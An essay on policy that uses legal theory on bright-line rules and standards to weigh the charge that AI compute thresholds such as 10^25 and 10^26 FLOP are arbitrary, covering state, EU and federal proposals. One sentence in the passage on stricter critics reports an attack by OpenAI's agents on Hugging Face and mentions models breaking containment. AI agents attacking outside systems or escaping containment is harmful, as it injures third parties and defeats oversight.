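# Bright-line rules, flexible standards and the charge that AI compute thresholds are arbitrary

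## Rules, standards and the AI thresholds in dispute

A legislature can write a law as a rule or as a standard. To prevent dangerous driving, for example, it can set a speed limit of 65 miles per hour or require drivers to keep to a speed that is "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions. On most days the two laws require much the same of most drivers, but they differ in when someone decides what the law requires.

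The posted limit is a rule, or bright line, a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, so applying it requires only a finding of fact. If the driver's speedometer and the officer's radar gun agree, there is little left to argue about. "Reasonable and prudent" is a standard, a command whose content officials and courts work out case by case after someone has acted. A driver stopped at 80 on a dry, empty road at noon can reply that 80 was prudent in those conditions. The officer may disagree, and no one knows what the law required of that driver until a judge decides.

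A legislature sets a speed limit to reduce the chance that somebody gets hurt, which also depends on rain, traffic, brakes and how long the driver has been awake. An officer at the roadside can measure speed but not that chance, so the rule uses speed as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the law's real concern. A proxy doesn't match its target in every case. A rested driver doing 70 in a sound car on an empty road breaks the law and endangers almost nobody. The rule is overinclusive here because it covers a case that its purpose does not reach. It is also underinclusive, because it leaves out cases that its purpose does reach, such as a driver legally doing 60 through fog on worn tyres.

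The same speed limit penalizes some harmless drivers and lets some dangerous ones through, and no choice of number eliminates both errors. Raising the limit to 75 spares more harmless drivers but lets more dangerous ones through, and lowering it to 55 does the reverse.

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI have mostly chosen bright-line rules over flexible standards. A developer takes on duties when it trains a model using more than a stated amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations. Critics call the amount arbitrary. In the autumn of 2026, that criticism centered on a proposal from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

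### What the thresholds count

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output, using a large body of data. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole process, and a compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at a particular total.

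The unit is easily confused with operations per second, which has almost the same abbreviation but measures how fast a machine runs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, confuses the two when it explains the thresholds in American bills. The laws count total operations, so a slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can cross a threshold that a fast one crosses in a week.

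Legislators write compute thresholds as powers of ten because totals of this size are awkward to write out. The two usual thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, look close but differ by a factor of ten. A data centre that performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 would take it about 290 days, or would take ten such data centres about 29 days. Every law and proposal in the table below uses a round power of ten rather than a figure such as 3 × 10^25. CSIS traces the higher figure, used in the United States, to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The European Union chose the lower one.

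The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models the law covers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that 12 developers had publicly disclosed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Far fewer were above 10^26 FLOP.

A law must also specify which operations count toward the threshold. California's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the 10^26 threshold, though neither stage crosses it alone.

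### The lines in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act attaches its duties to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has the relevant capabilities, but the developer may try to rebut this. American laws speak of "frontier models" and "frontier developers", and most add a dollar threshold so that the heavier duties fall on big companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as one emerging framework with closely matching definitions.

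At the federal level there is so far only a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains the definitions, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the duties for each size of developer. A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations written mainly for the federal government.

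| Law or proposal | Compute line | Money test | What crossing the line triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enacted 2024) | 10^25 | None | Notification within two weeks; risk assessment and mitigation, security measures, incident reports | Rijo; CSIS |
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | 10^26 | "Large" developers: over $500 million in annual gross revenue | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours where danger is imminent | Counsel Stack; Rijo |
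| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended March 2026) | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue, as in California | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Rijo; CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue test for "large" developers, on California's pattern | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports and compulsory third-party evaluation | Future of Privacy Forum; CSIS |
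| FRONTIER Act (pending in the House) | 10^26 | Over 36 months, "large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending; "very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All developers: transparency and incident reports. Large: also a published framework, yearly audit and registration. Very large: also continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier | U.S. House of Representatives; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
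| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | 10^25 | Needed for any coverage: over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Safety framework, reports on new models, risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days, independent evaluation, security programme | Anthropic |

The role of money differs from row to row. The EU threshold includes no financial test. In California and under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that crosses the compute line is a frontier developer whatever it earns, and the dollar tests determine what further obligations it has. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that meets neither dollar test has no obligations, however large its model.

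The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act goes beyond transparency duties. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, including its use inside the company, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for the ordinary duties. A small company that trains past 10^26 would be subject to this power from the day it began.

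The bill's spending tests address an objection raised in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. It objected that an earlier draft used revenue alone, so a laboratory with plenty of capital but no sales could train frontier models without having any obligations under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the bill now fixes this, and estimates that about five companies fall in the top tier. The fix is only partial, because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to be in the "large" tier. A laboratory with no revenue would stay out of that tier however much it spent, though it would still have to file the basic reports. Anthropic's version requires only one of the two tests, so the tier would include that laboratory once its research spending passed $1 billion a year.

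These dollar figures are bright lines too, and their drafters disagree on them. A "large" developer in California has revenue above $500 million in a single year. The FRONTIER Act sets the line at revenue above $50 million over three years, but the developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI. These laws also use numbers to define the harm they are meant to prevent. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

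The FRONTIER Act would let an official at the Department of Commerce adjust the compute and dollar thresholds, with the aim of covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaving out those that do not. That aim is very nearly the definition of a rule that is neither overinclusive nor underinclusive. But the official may only increase the thresholds. Commerce could therefore correct a threshold that had come to cover harmless models, but if dangerous models started to appear below 10^26, Congress would have to pass another law. In its framework, Anthropic asks for a review of the criteria at least once a year and does not limit it to increases. Anthropic also concedes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

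None of the federal text is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors as of mid-November, after midterm elections that gave the Democrats majorities in the next Congress. If the bill passed, it would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this clause.

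### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued hardest against the lower threshold. His complaint was at first about competitors. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Sacks answered on X that the leading companies were free to do so by themselves and did not need outside evaluators to police rivals "who aren't even at the frontier", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

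The dispute turned to the compute threshold a month later. On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals of the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The next day Sacks published a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

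Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay asking for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) paraphrases his argument that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, about a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. In his view, the threshold would therefore cover developers of much less capable systems, and compliance costs would fall hardest on the companies least able to afford them.

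That last step makes economic sense. Suppose that the reports, evaluators and security work cost $5 million a year regardless of a company's size. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend 12.5 per cent.

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of acting from self-interest. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026), an article wholly on his side, quotes his reply to the November essay: "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious". Regulatory capture means that an industry's established firms bend regulation to their own advantage. Anthropic disputes the charge and points to the exemptions for small developers in the bills it has supported. The accusation may be worth making, but it concerns who would gain from the law. A company's motives don't determine whether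 the threshold it proposes is well placed.

The claim about startups is easier to check because the June framework has a scope clause. The framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meet one of two dollar thresholds, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The $40 million company meets neither dollar threshold, so it would pay nothing. The same is true of any startup below both.

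A hypothetical startup earns $40 million a year, spends $300 million a year on AI and trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that the model carries systemic risk, but no American law or proposal in the table covers the company. The startup then trains a larger model, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, on the same finances. It is now a frontier developer in California, and under the FRONTIER Act it would have to provide transparency and incident reports and could be subject to emergency orders. Anthropic's proposal would still place no obligations on it. For a small company like this, Anthropic's proposal is therefore lighter than the FRONTIER Act, even though its compute threshold is lower.

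The companies added by the lower compute threshold are rich. For example, an established software firm with $2 billion a year in AI revenue might have a model at 3 × 10^25, about a thirtieth of the computation behind the leading models. California's law and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the firm, but Anthropic's framework would cover it in full. If the model is harmless, the framework is overinclusive here, and Sacks has a point. The dollar tests do not rebut it, because they show only that the firm can afford the reports.

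His word "eventually" also matters, because more developers will cross the compute threshold as hardware improves. Twelve had passed 10^25 by the middle of 2025. Once nearly every serious developer has passed it, the compute test will exclude almost none of them, and the dollar tests will determine who is covered. The revenue threshold rises only with inflation, so more companies would cross it each year in a fast-growing industry. That is a fair reason for the annual review. But the thresholds would not cover "most of Silicon Valley" unless most companies there came to earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research.

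A second way a startup could be covered is by fine-tuning a large model that someone else has trained, as many startups do. California's definition largely prevents this, because it is based on the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. Anthropic's clause covers those who "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 FLOP, and people could dispute whether a company that adapts a large model has developed it. The dollar tests would still exclude a small company, but a drafter who wanted to reassure startups could use California's wording.

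All of this assumes that the draft bill keeps the framework's dollar tests. Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also uses the June tests to explain who would have to comply. If the draft had the compute line but not the dollar tests, Sacks's warning about startups would be valid.

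Whether the factor of a hundred matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to regulate whoever leads the field, a fixed number soon covers the wrong companies as the leaders use more compute, and 10^25 looks badly out of date. Anthropic says its thresholds instead reflect its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. On that view the distance to the leaders doesn't matter, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2024 does not become safe when larger models exist in 2026. Sacks would need to show that models between 10^25 and 10^26 are harmless, and the ratio alone is not evidence of that. Anthropic's framework doesn't show that they are dangerous either, since its scope clause gives the number without the evidence behind it. How closely compute tracks capability is a separate and large question.

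People who want stricter law also criticize these thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that a test of size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand*, thezvi makes a similar objection to the draft bill's harm thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, since the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 fell far below them. Cimino answers that the draft does require a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, so the gap is mainly in the power to block a model. A single threshold can cover too much, as Sacks fears, and also too little, as Newsom feared, and the same is true of a speed limit of 65.

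Some critics would drop the compute line. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date and that regulators would find it hard to keep the criteria current. They add that a growing share of a system's capability comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, which a count of training operations leaves out. They would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Anthropic's dollar tests go some way in that direction. But a law that covers large developers needs a number to define "large", and someone can call that number arbitrary too.

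This dispute raises two questions. The first is whether arbitrariness is a defect of every bright line, or whether compute thresholds suffer from it in some way that speed limits, tax brackets and age limits do not. Sacks asks why the threshold is 10^25 and not somewhat higher or lower, but one can ask the same about 65 miles per hour, the age of 18 or $500 million in revenue. The second question is when lawmakers should accept some misclassified cases, such as the rested driver at 70 or the software firm with the middling model, in exchange for a law that is easy to apply and predict.

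## Four things "arbitrary" can mean

Someone who calls a legal line arbitrary may mean any of four things: that the line could as well have been drawn slightly elsewhere, that a tiny difference between two cases leads to a large difference in how they are treated, that nobody gave reasons for the number, or that the quantity the law measures is a poor guide to the law's purpose. A line can be open to one of these complaints and not the others. For example, a highway department may publish excellent reasons for a speed limit of 65, even though 64 would have done nearly as well.

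### A line that could stand slightly elsewhere

Kentucky once taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 of debt, unless the debt fell due within five years. A utility company with long-term bonds argued that the exemption for shorter loans denied it equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court agreed in *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman*, decided on 30 April 1928. Justice Sutherland, writing for the majority, saw no difference between the two groups of borrowers that could justify taxing only one of them.

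Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, and his dissent has had a more lasting influence than the decision. He wrote that the law has to distinguish between extremes such as night and day or childhood and maturity, so a legislature must set a point between them or courts must settle on one gradually over many cases. Looked at alone, he said, the point seems arbitrary, because it might nearly as well be a little to one side. But since a point is necessary and can't be derived from mathematics or logic, Holmes concluded that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

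He also defended using loan length as the measure. Large loans on the money market tended to run for many years, while families borrowing against their houses usually took short loans. He argued that Kentucky could reasonably tax the long loans and exempt the short ones, and that a few exceptions to the pattern would not make the law invalid. Sutherland objected mainly to the measure, so this part of the dissent addresses his objection more directly than the famous passage about lines does.

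That passage draws on an old puzzle, the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. The same argument applies to training compute. A model trained with 10^20 operations can't help anyone build a weapon, and one more operation never turns a harmless model into a dangerous one, so no model is dangerous, however large. Starting from a dangerous model and removing one operation at a time seems to show that every model is dangerous, however small.

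Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that a sharp boundary exists but that nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists hold that the word's meaning is compatible with many boundaries. A legislature can act without settling this, because on either view it cannot find a single correct boundary. On both views, some boundaries are still plainly wrong, such as three grains for a heap or 10^18 operations for a dangerous language model.

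The complaint about placement therefore applies to every line drawn through a continuous quantity, so it is no argument against any particular one. It becomes an argument only when the alternative position is far away rather than slightly elsewhere. Lawmakers usually move speed limits by 5 miles per hour, about 8 per cent of 65. The compute thresholds they have chosen between so far, 10^25 and 10^26, differ by a factor of ten, which is not a slight adjustment. Most of the models that Epoch AI counted lie between the two.

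Sacks thinks 10^25 is far too low, which in Holmes's terms means very wide of any reasonable mark. Holmes answered a different complaint, so pointing out that every line is arbitrary does not answer Sacks.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. Christopher Simmons had committed a murder in Missouri at 17, and the state had sentenced him to death. In 1989 the Court had allowed executions for crimes committed at 16 and 17, so the decision moved the line from 16 to 18.

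Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, conceded the usual objections to a fixed age, that the qualities that set juveniles apart do not vanish at 18 and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. He answered that "a line must be drawn", and he chose 18 because society already uses that age for many purposes, such as voting and serving on a jury. There may be no best number between 17 and 19, but one that people already know and use has an advantage over the others.

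Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied in dissent that the Court did not need a line, because a jury could weigh each defendant's maturity along with everything else about the case. Kennedy thought there was too great a risk that the brutality of a murder would overwhelm any argument based on youth. Their disagreement shows a limit to Holmes's reasoning, which assumes that "a line or point there must be". Where officials can examine each case at reasonable cost and with tolerable accuracy, anyone relying on that assumption has to defend it first.

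### How American courts review a number

Holmes's position later prevailed for most economic and social legislation. In *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas* (1974), residents challenged a zoning rule that let at most two unrelated people share a house, and asked why three or four could not. Justice William Douglas answered that every line leaves out some people whom the legislature might well have included, quoting Holmes in a footnote. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court called the precise coordinates of such a line "virtually unreviewable". A legislature doesn't have to state its reasons, as long as a court can imagine a rational one.

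Government agencies get less freedom. The leading example for numerical lines is *WorldCom, Inc. v. FCC* (2001), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulators. The Federal Communications Commission had capped the prices that local telephone companies charged long-distance carriers for connecting calls. In 1999 it decided to relax the caps wherever competition had developed. Measuring competition directly would have required a slow market study of each area, so the FCC instead used the share of a local company's wire centres (the buildings where its lines meet) in which competitors had installed their own equipment.

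For one kind of service, the local company gained some freedom over prices once competitors had equipment in 15 per cent of an area's wire centres, and was released from the caps at 50 per cent. WorldCom, AT&T and others objected that the measure was poor and the percentages arbitrary. Judge David Sentelle rejected both arguments in his opinion for the court (2001). He accepted that the measure might be a poor guide to market share. But equipment that a competitor has paid for and can't easily use elsewhere stays in place even if the competitor fails, so a local company gains little by driving the competitor out. The FCC therefore had a reason to use the presence of equipment to judge the risk that local companies would drive out competitors. It could also take into account that the test was easy to administer.

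Sentelle drew on earlier cases to assess the percentages. An agency "may not pluck a number out of thin air", but it doesn't have to find the best number. The court asks whether the figure lies within a "zone of reasonableness" and whether the agency has explained how it relates to the problem. The FCC had looked at real markets and found, for example, that equipment in about 18 per cent of wire centres was associated with more than 2,000 miles of competing fibre. That evidence doesn't single out 15 per cent over 14 or 20, and the court did not require evidence that would.

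This leaves several ways for an agency to lose. It can offer no reasons, or call the number a policy choice without further explanation, which Sentelle said was not enough. It can choose a figure that has no relationship to the problem, or change its approach without explaining why. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the same court threw out a rule that barred any cable company from serving more than 30 per cent of American subscribers. The FCC had already lost a case over the same percentage in 2001. The court found that the FCC had failed to take proper account of competition from satellite television, which was a large part of the market. It did not object that the FCC could as easily have picked 31 per cent.

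The difference between legislatures and agencies matters for AI law. A developer that sued California over its 10^26 threshold would probably fail if it argued that the legislature never justified the number. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Department then raised the threshold to 10^27, a challenger could ask for the department's reasons. American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, under a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), so the department could not rely on a justification it worked out after someone sued.

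### A tiny difference with a large effect

Adam Kolber, an American law professor, examined the second complaint in "Smooth and Bumpy Laws" (2014). He calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the legal result, and bumpy if such a change alters the result dramatically or not at all. Someone who was slightly careless and injured another person may owe millions of dollars, but would have owed nothing after taking slightly more care. Someone who used a little too much force in self-defence may spend years in prison, but would have gone free after using a little less.

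Carelessness, excessive force, blame and harm all come in degrees. Kolber argues that a smooth law will often match them better than one that sorts everybody into two groups. He accepts that smooth laws can cost more to run and that the law can't avoid drawing lines, but he denies that the lines must have such drastic effects.

His examples also show that standards can have the same fault as bright lines. "Reasonable care" is a standard, and legal treatment changes as abruptly under it as at any numerical threshold. Replacing a compute threshold with a duty on models that pose "unreasonable risk" would therefore not remove the sudden change in treatment.

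Income tax illustrates the alternative. Suppose a country's tax rate rises from 20 per cent to 30 per cent at an income of $50,000. If the higher rate applies only to income above that line, the line is a kink, and crossing it changes only the tax on further dollars. If the higher rate applies to all of a person's income once they cross the line, the line is a notch, and their total tax jumps.

| Income | Left after tax, with a kink | Left after tax, with a notch |
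|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $50,001 | $40,000.70 | $35,000.70 |
| $57,143 | $45,000 | $40,000 |
| $60,000 | $47,000 | $42,000 |

The two systems use the same line and the same rates. With the kink, the first dollar above $50,000 is taxed 30 cents instead of 20, so crossing the line costs an extra 10 cents. With the notch, the same dollar raises the tax bill by about $5,000, so anyone earning between $50,000 and roughly $57,143 would take home more by earning exactly $50,000.

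The complaint about placement is also much weaker against a kink than against a notch. If the legislature moves the kink from $50,000 to $51,000, nobody's tax changes by more than $100. If it moves the notch by the same amount, everyone between the two figures saves about $5,000, which gives people good reason to argue over exactly where the notch goes.

Other familiar lines include both kinks and notches. Many jurisdictions raise the fine with the driver's speed, so a driver one mile per hour over the limit faces a small penalty, if any. Ordinary tax brackets are kinks. The age limit in *Roper* is an extreme notch, since a court can't impose part of a death sentence. Firm-size thresholds are usually notches too. An American private employer that reaches 50 workers has to offer family and medical leave to all eligible staff, not just the fiftieth worker.

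AI thresholds are notches too. Suppose, as in the startup example, that compliance costs $5 million a year. A large developer in California whose biggest model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations would pay none of this. With 2 per cent more computation, at 1.01 × 10^26, it would pay the full $5 million, and it would pay the same at 10^27. The cost is bumpy in both of Kolber's senses, because it jumps at the line and then stays flat while compute grows tenfold.

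How much that matters depends on the size of the jump. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $5 million is 1 per cent, while the tax notch above took 10 per cent of the taxpayer's income. A developer that has to publish a few documents has a weaker complaint than one that has to stop a product launch. The EU lets a developer argue that its model should be exempt from the duties, which makes the jump less certain, but it is just as large for developers whose argument fails.

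A legislature can also divide one large jump into several smaller ones. The FCC did this when it gave local telephone companies a little freedom at 15 per cent and more at 50. The FRONTIER Act's dollar tiers work similarly for a company that grows after it has trained a frontier model, but a rich company that trains its first frontier model would still take on all its duties at once. Anthropic's proposal would impose all its duties at once on everyone it covers.

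Making the burden rise smoothly with compute would be harder. A government could charge a fee for each operation above the line, but a duty to publish a safety framework can't be scaled in the same way. The government could still ask for shorter reports and less frequent outside evaluation just above the line than far beyond it. The sudden change in treatment is therefore a fair objection to the AI thresholds as drafted, but it concerns the duties attached to the line, and lawmakers could meet much of it without moving the number. A gentler design would also weaken the incentive for developers to stop just short of the line.

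### A number without reasons

The higher American figure first appeared in law in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required developers of powerful models to report to the government on their training, security and test results. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models had to be reported and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not explain how its drafters chose this interim figure.

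The order set a second threshold, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. This threshold is a thousand times lower, which suggests that the drafters considered danger as well as size, since a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. But the order didn't show how this number was derived either.

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The general line was therefore about five times higher than GPT-4's training compute. This would make sense if the White House wanted to watch the next generation of models and leave existing ones alone, though that is an inference from the numbers. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before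 the department finalized the rule. The placeholder figure remained in the state laws that borrowed it.

The European Commission explained its threshold more fully in December 2023, when it published answers to common questions about the newly agreed AI Act. It said that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission thought it reasonable to place extra duties on the developers of models above the line because nobody yet understood well enough what those models could do. The preamble to the Act describes the figure as an initial threshold and compute as one of several approximations of capability. It adds that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Act gives the Commission power to change it.

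Both governments were looking at the same few models. The main practical effect of the tenfold gap in 2023 was that Europe's threshold covered GPT-4, the best existing model, and America's did not. This was a disagreement about policy that no measurement of GPT-4's training operations could have settled.

A critic can also use the European reasons to attack the number. The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If leading models now take a hundred times as much computation, as Sacks says, a model at 10^25 may no longer come close to matching them. His objection therefore has more force against the EU's threshold than against Anthropic's, which does not depend on the leading models.

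An explanation is useful in practice because numbers need updating. A legislature may have chosen a good number without writing down why, but an official who has to update it can't tell whether it still works without knowing what it was meant to do. For the 10^26 threshold in American law, the official would have to guess. Speed limits, age limits and compute thresholds can all be set with or without published reasons, and publishing the reasons would answer this complaint.

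### Sixty days, ninety days or fourteen

A newer number in the AI debate is a waiting period. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next ones. In a passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei put the wait at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and said a qualified agency should be able to lengthen it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

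Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The legal waiting period that Amodei wants is four to six and a half times as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment and finds it hopelessly inadequate.

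The two numbers can be consistent, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage, while a law would make the rivals wait too. Anthropic also describes its own waiting period as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* links the shorter wait to investor pressure, and reports Amodei's argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

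That argument supports having a waiting period, but does little to support making it 14 days. A wait of three days or 100 days would also stop the new model from starting at once. To defend a particular length, someone has to say what should happen during the wait and how long that takes, or how much delay the country needs overall.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the second of these. His model assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a company's models. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges from a speculative model, so they can't show that any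 particular number of days is right, but people can use them to debate what a longer wait would achieve.

The real delay should be shorter than the sum of the waits, because Anthropic can keep doing research with its older models during each one. Häggström supposes that the company needs six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days. Lifland's estimates for the longer period are much shorter than that total.

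Critics who call Amodei's proposal too weak think its waiting periods are far too short, not that he could just as well have said 61 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the periods "too fast" in remarks that Common Dreams quoted from TechCrunch. He believes they would let companies come dangerously close to full self-improvement. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. Sacks likewise thinks 10^25 is far from the right number, but he finds it too strict.

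The waiting period also needs a second threshold, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone has to decide how much greater is significant. Amodei's fifth principle has the same problem. He would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap the computing power that companies use. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for those thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. A number that hasn't been set can't be arbitrary, but the agency would have to set one or decide case by case. An American agency that picked a number would need reasons that could survive the kind of review the FCC faced.

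### A poor measure of what matters

The remaining complaint is that the law measures the wrong thing. A legislature could choose 10^26 operations carefully, publish its reasons and make the duties increase gradually above that threshold, and the law would still work badly if the number of training operations were a poor guide to whether a model was dangerous. Newsom made this complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, and Ball and Ramakrishnan make it too.

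The charge that a rule uses a poor proxy can't be answered by saying that all lines are alike. Every proxy misclassifies some cases, but some do so far more often than others. A law that used height to decide who may drive would be as precise as one that used age, but much worse. Sutherland and Holmes disagreed about whether the length of a loan indicated what kind of borrower had taken it out. The telephone companies lost because the FCC could show a connection, though a loose one, between the equipment it counted and the competition it cared about.

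Compute needs the same kind of connection, and establishing it requires evidence about how often models above a threshold have dangerous capabilities, how often models below it lack them, and whether officials could measure anything else that would sort the models better.

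## When it pays to settle a law's content in advance

Working out which AI models are dangerous costs money, whether a legislature pays for the work before it passes a law or companies and courts pay for it afterwards. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, built an economic theory of legal form on that choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards only by when someone settles the law's content.

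*General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Kaplow's encyclopedia entry, illustrates this with water pollution. A legislature can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave courts to decide which ones are hazardous. Writing the list takes more work, because officials have to study many chemicals and decide how much of each is safe. Some of that work will be wasted on chemicals that no factory ever discharges.

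The savings come later, when a factory owner who has the list only needs to look up a chemical. Under the general ban, she may need a toxicologist to study it and a lawyer to predict how a court would interpret the study. If a case under the ban reaches court, the judge has to hear experts on the same question.

The list also affects what factories do. Without it, one owner may discharge a poison, wrongly believing it is safe, while another gives up a harmless process out of caution. Kaplow argues that people will usually comply better with a law they can look up. He thinks this can be true even if courts would draw finer distinctions under a standard, because those distinctions change people's conduct only if people can predict them.

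### The break-even point

The government pays to write a law once, but somebody pays each time the law is applied, so the cheaper form depends on the number of applications. Let P be the cost of writing the law, a the cost of each application (advice and enforcement together) and n the number of applications. The subscripts R and S stand for the rule and the standard. The rule costs P_R + n × a_R in total, and the standard costs P_S + n × a_S. The two totals are equal at:

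n* = (P_R − P_S) / (a_S − a_R)

With fewer applications than n*, the standard is cheaper, and with more, the rule is.

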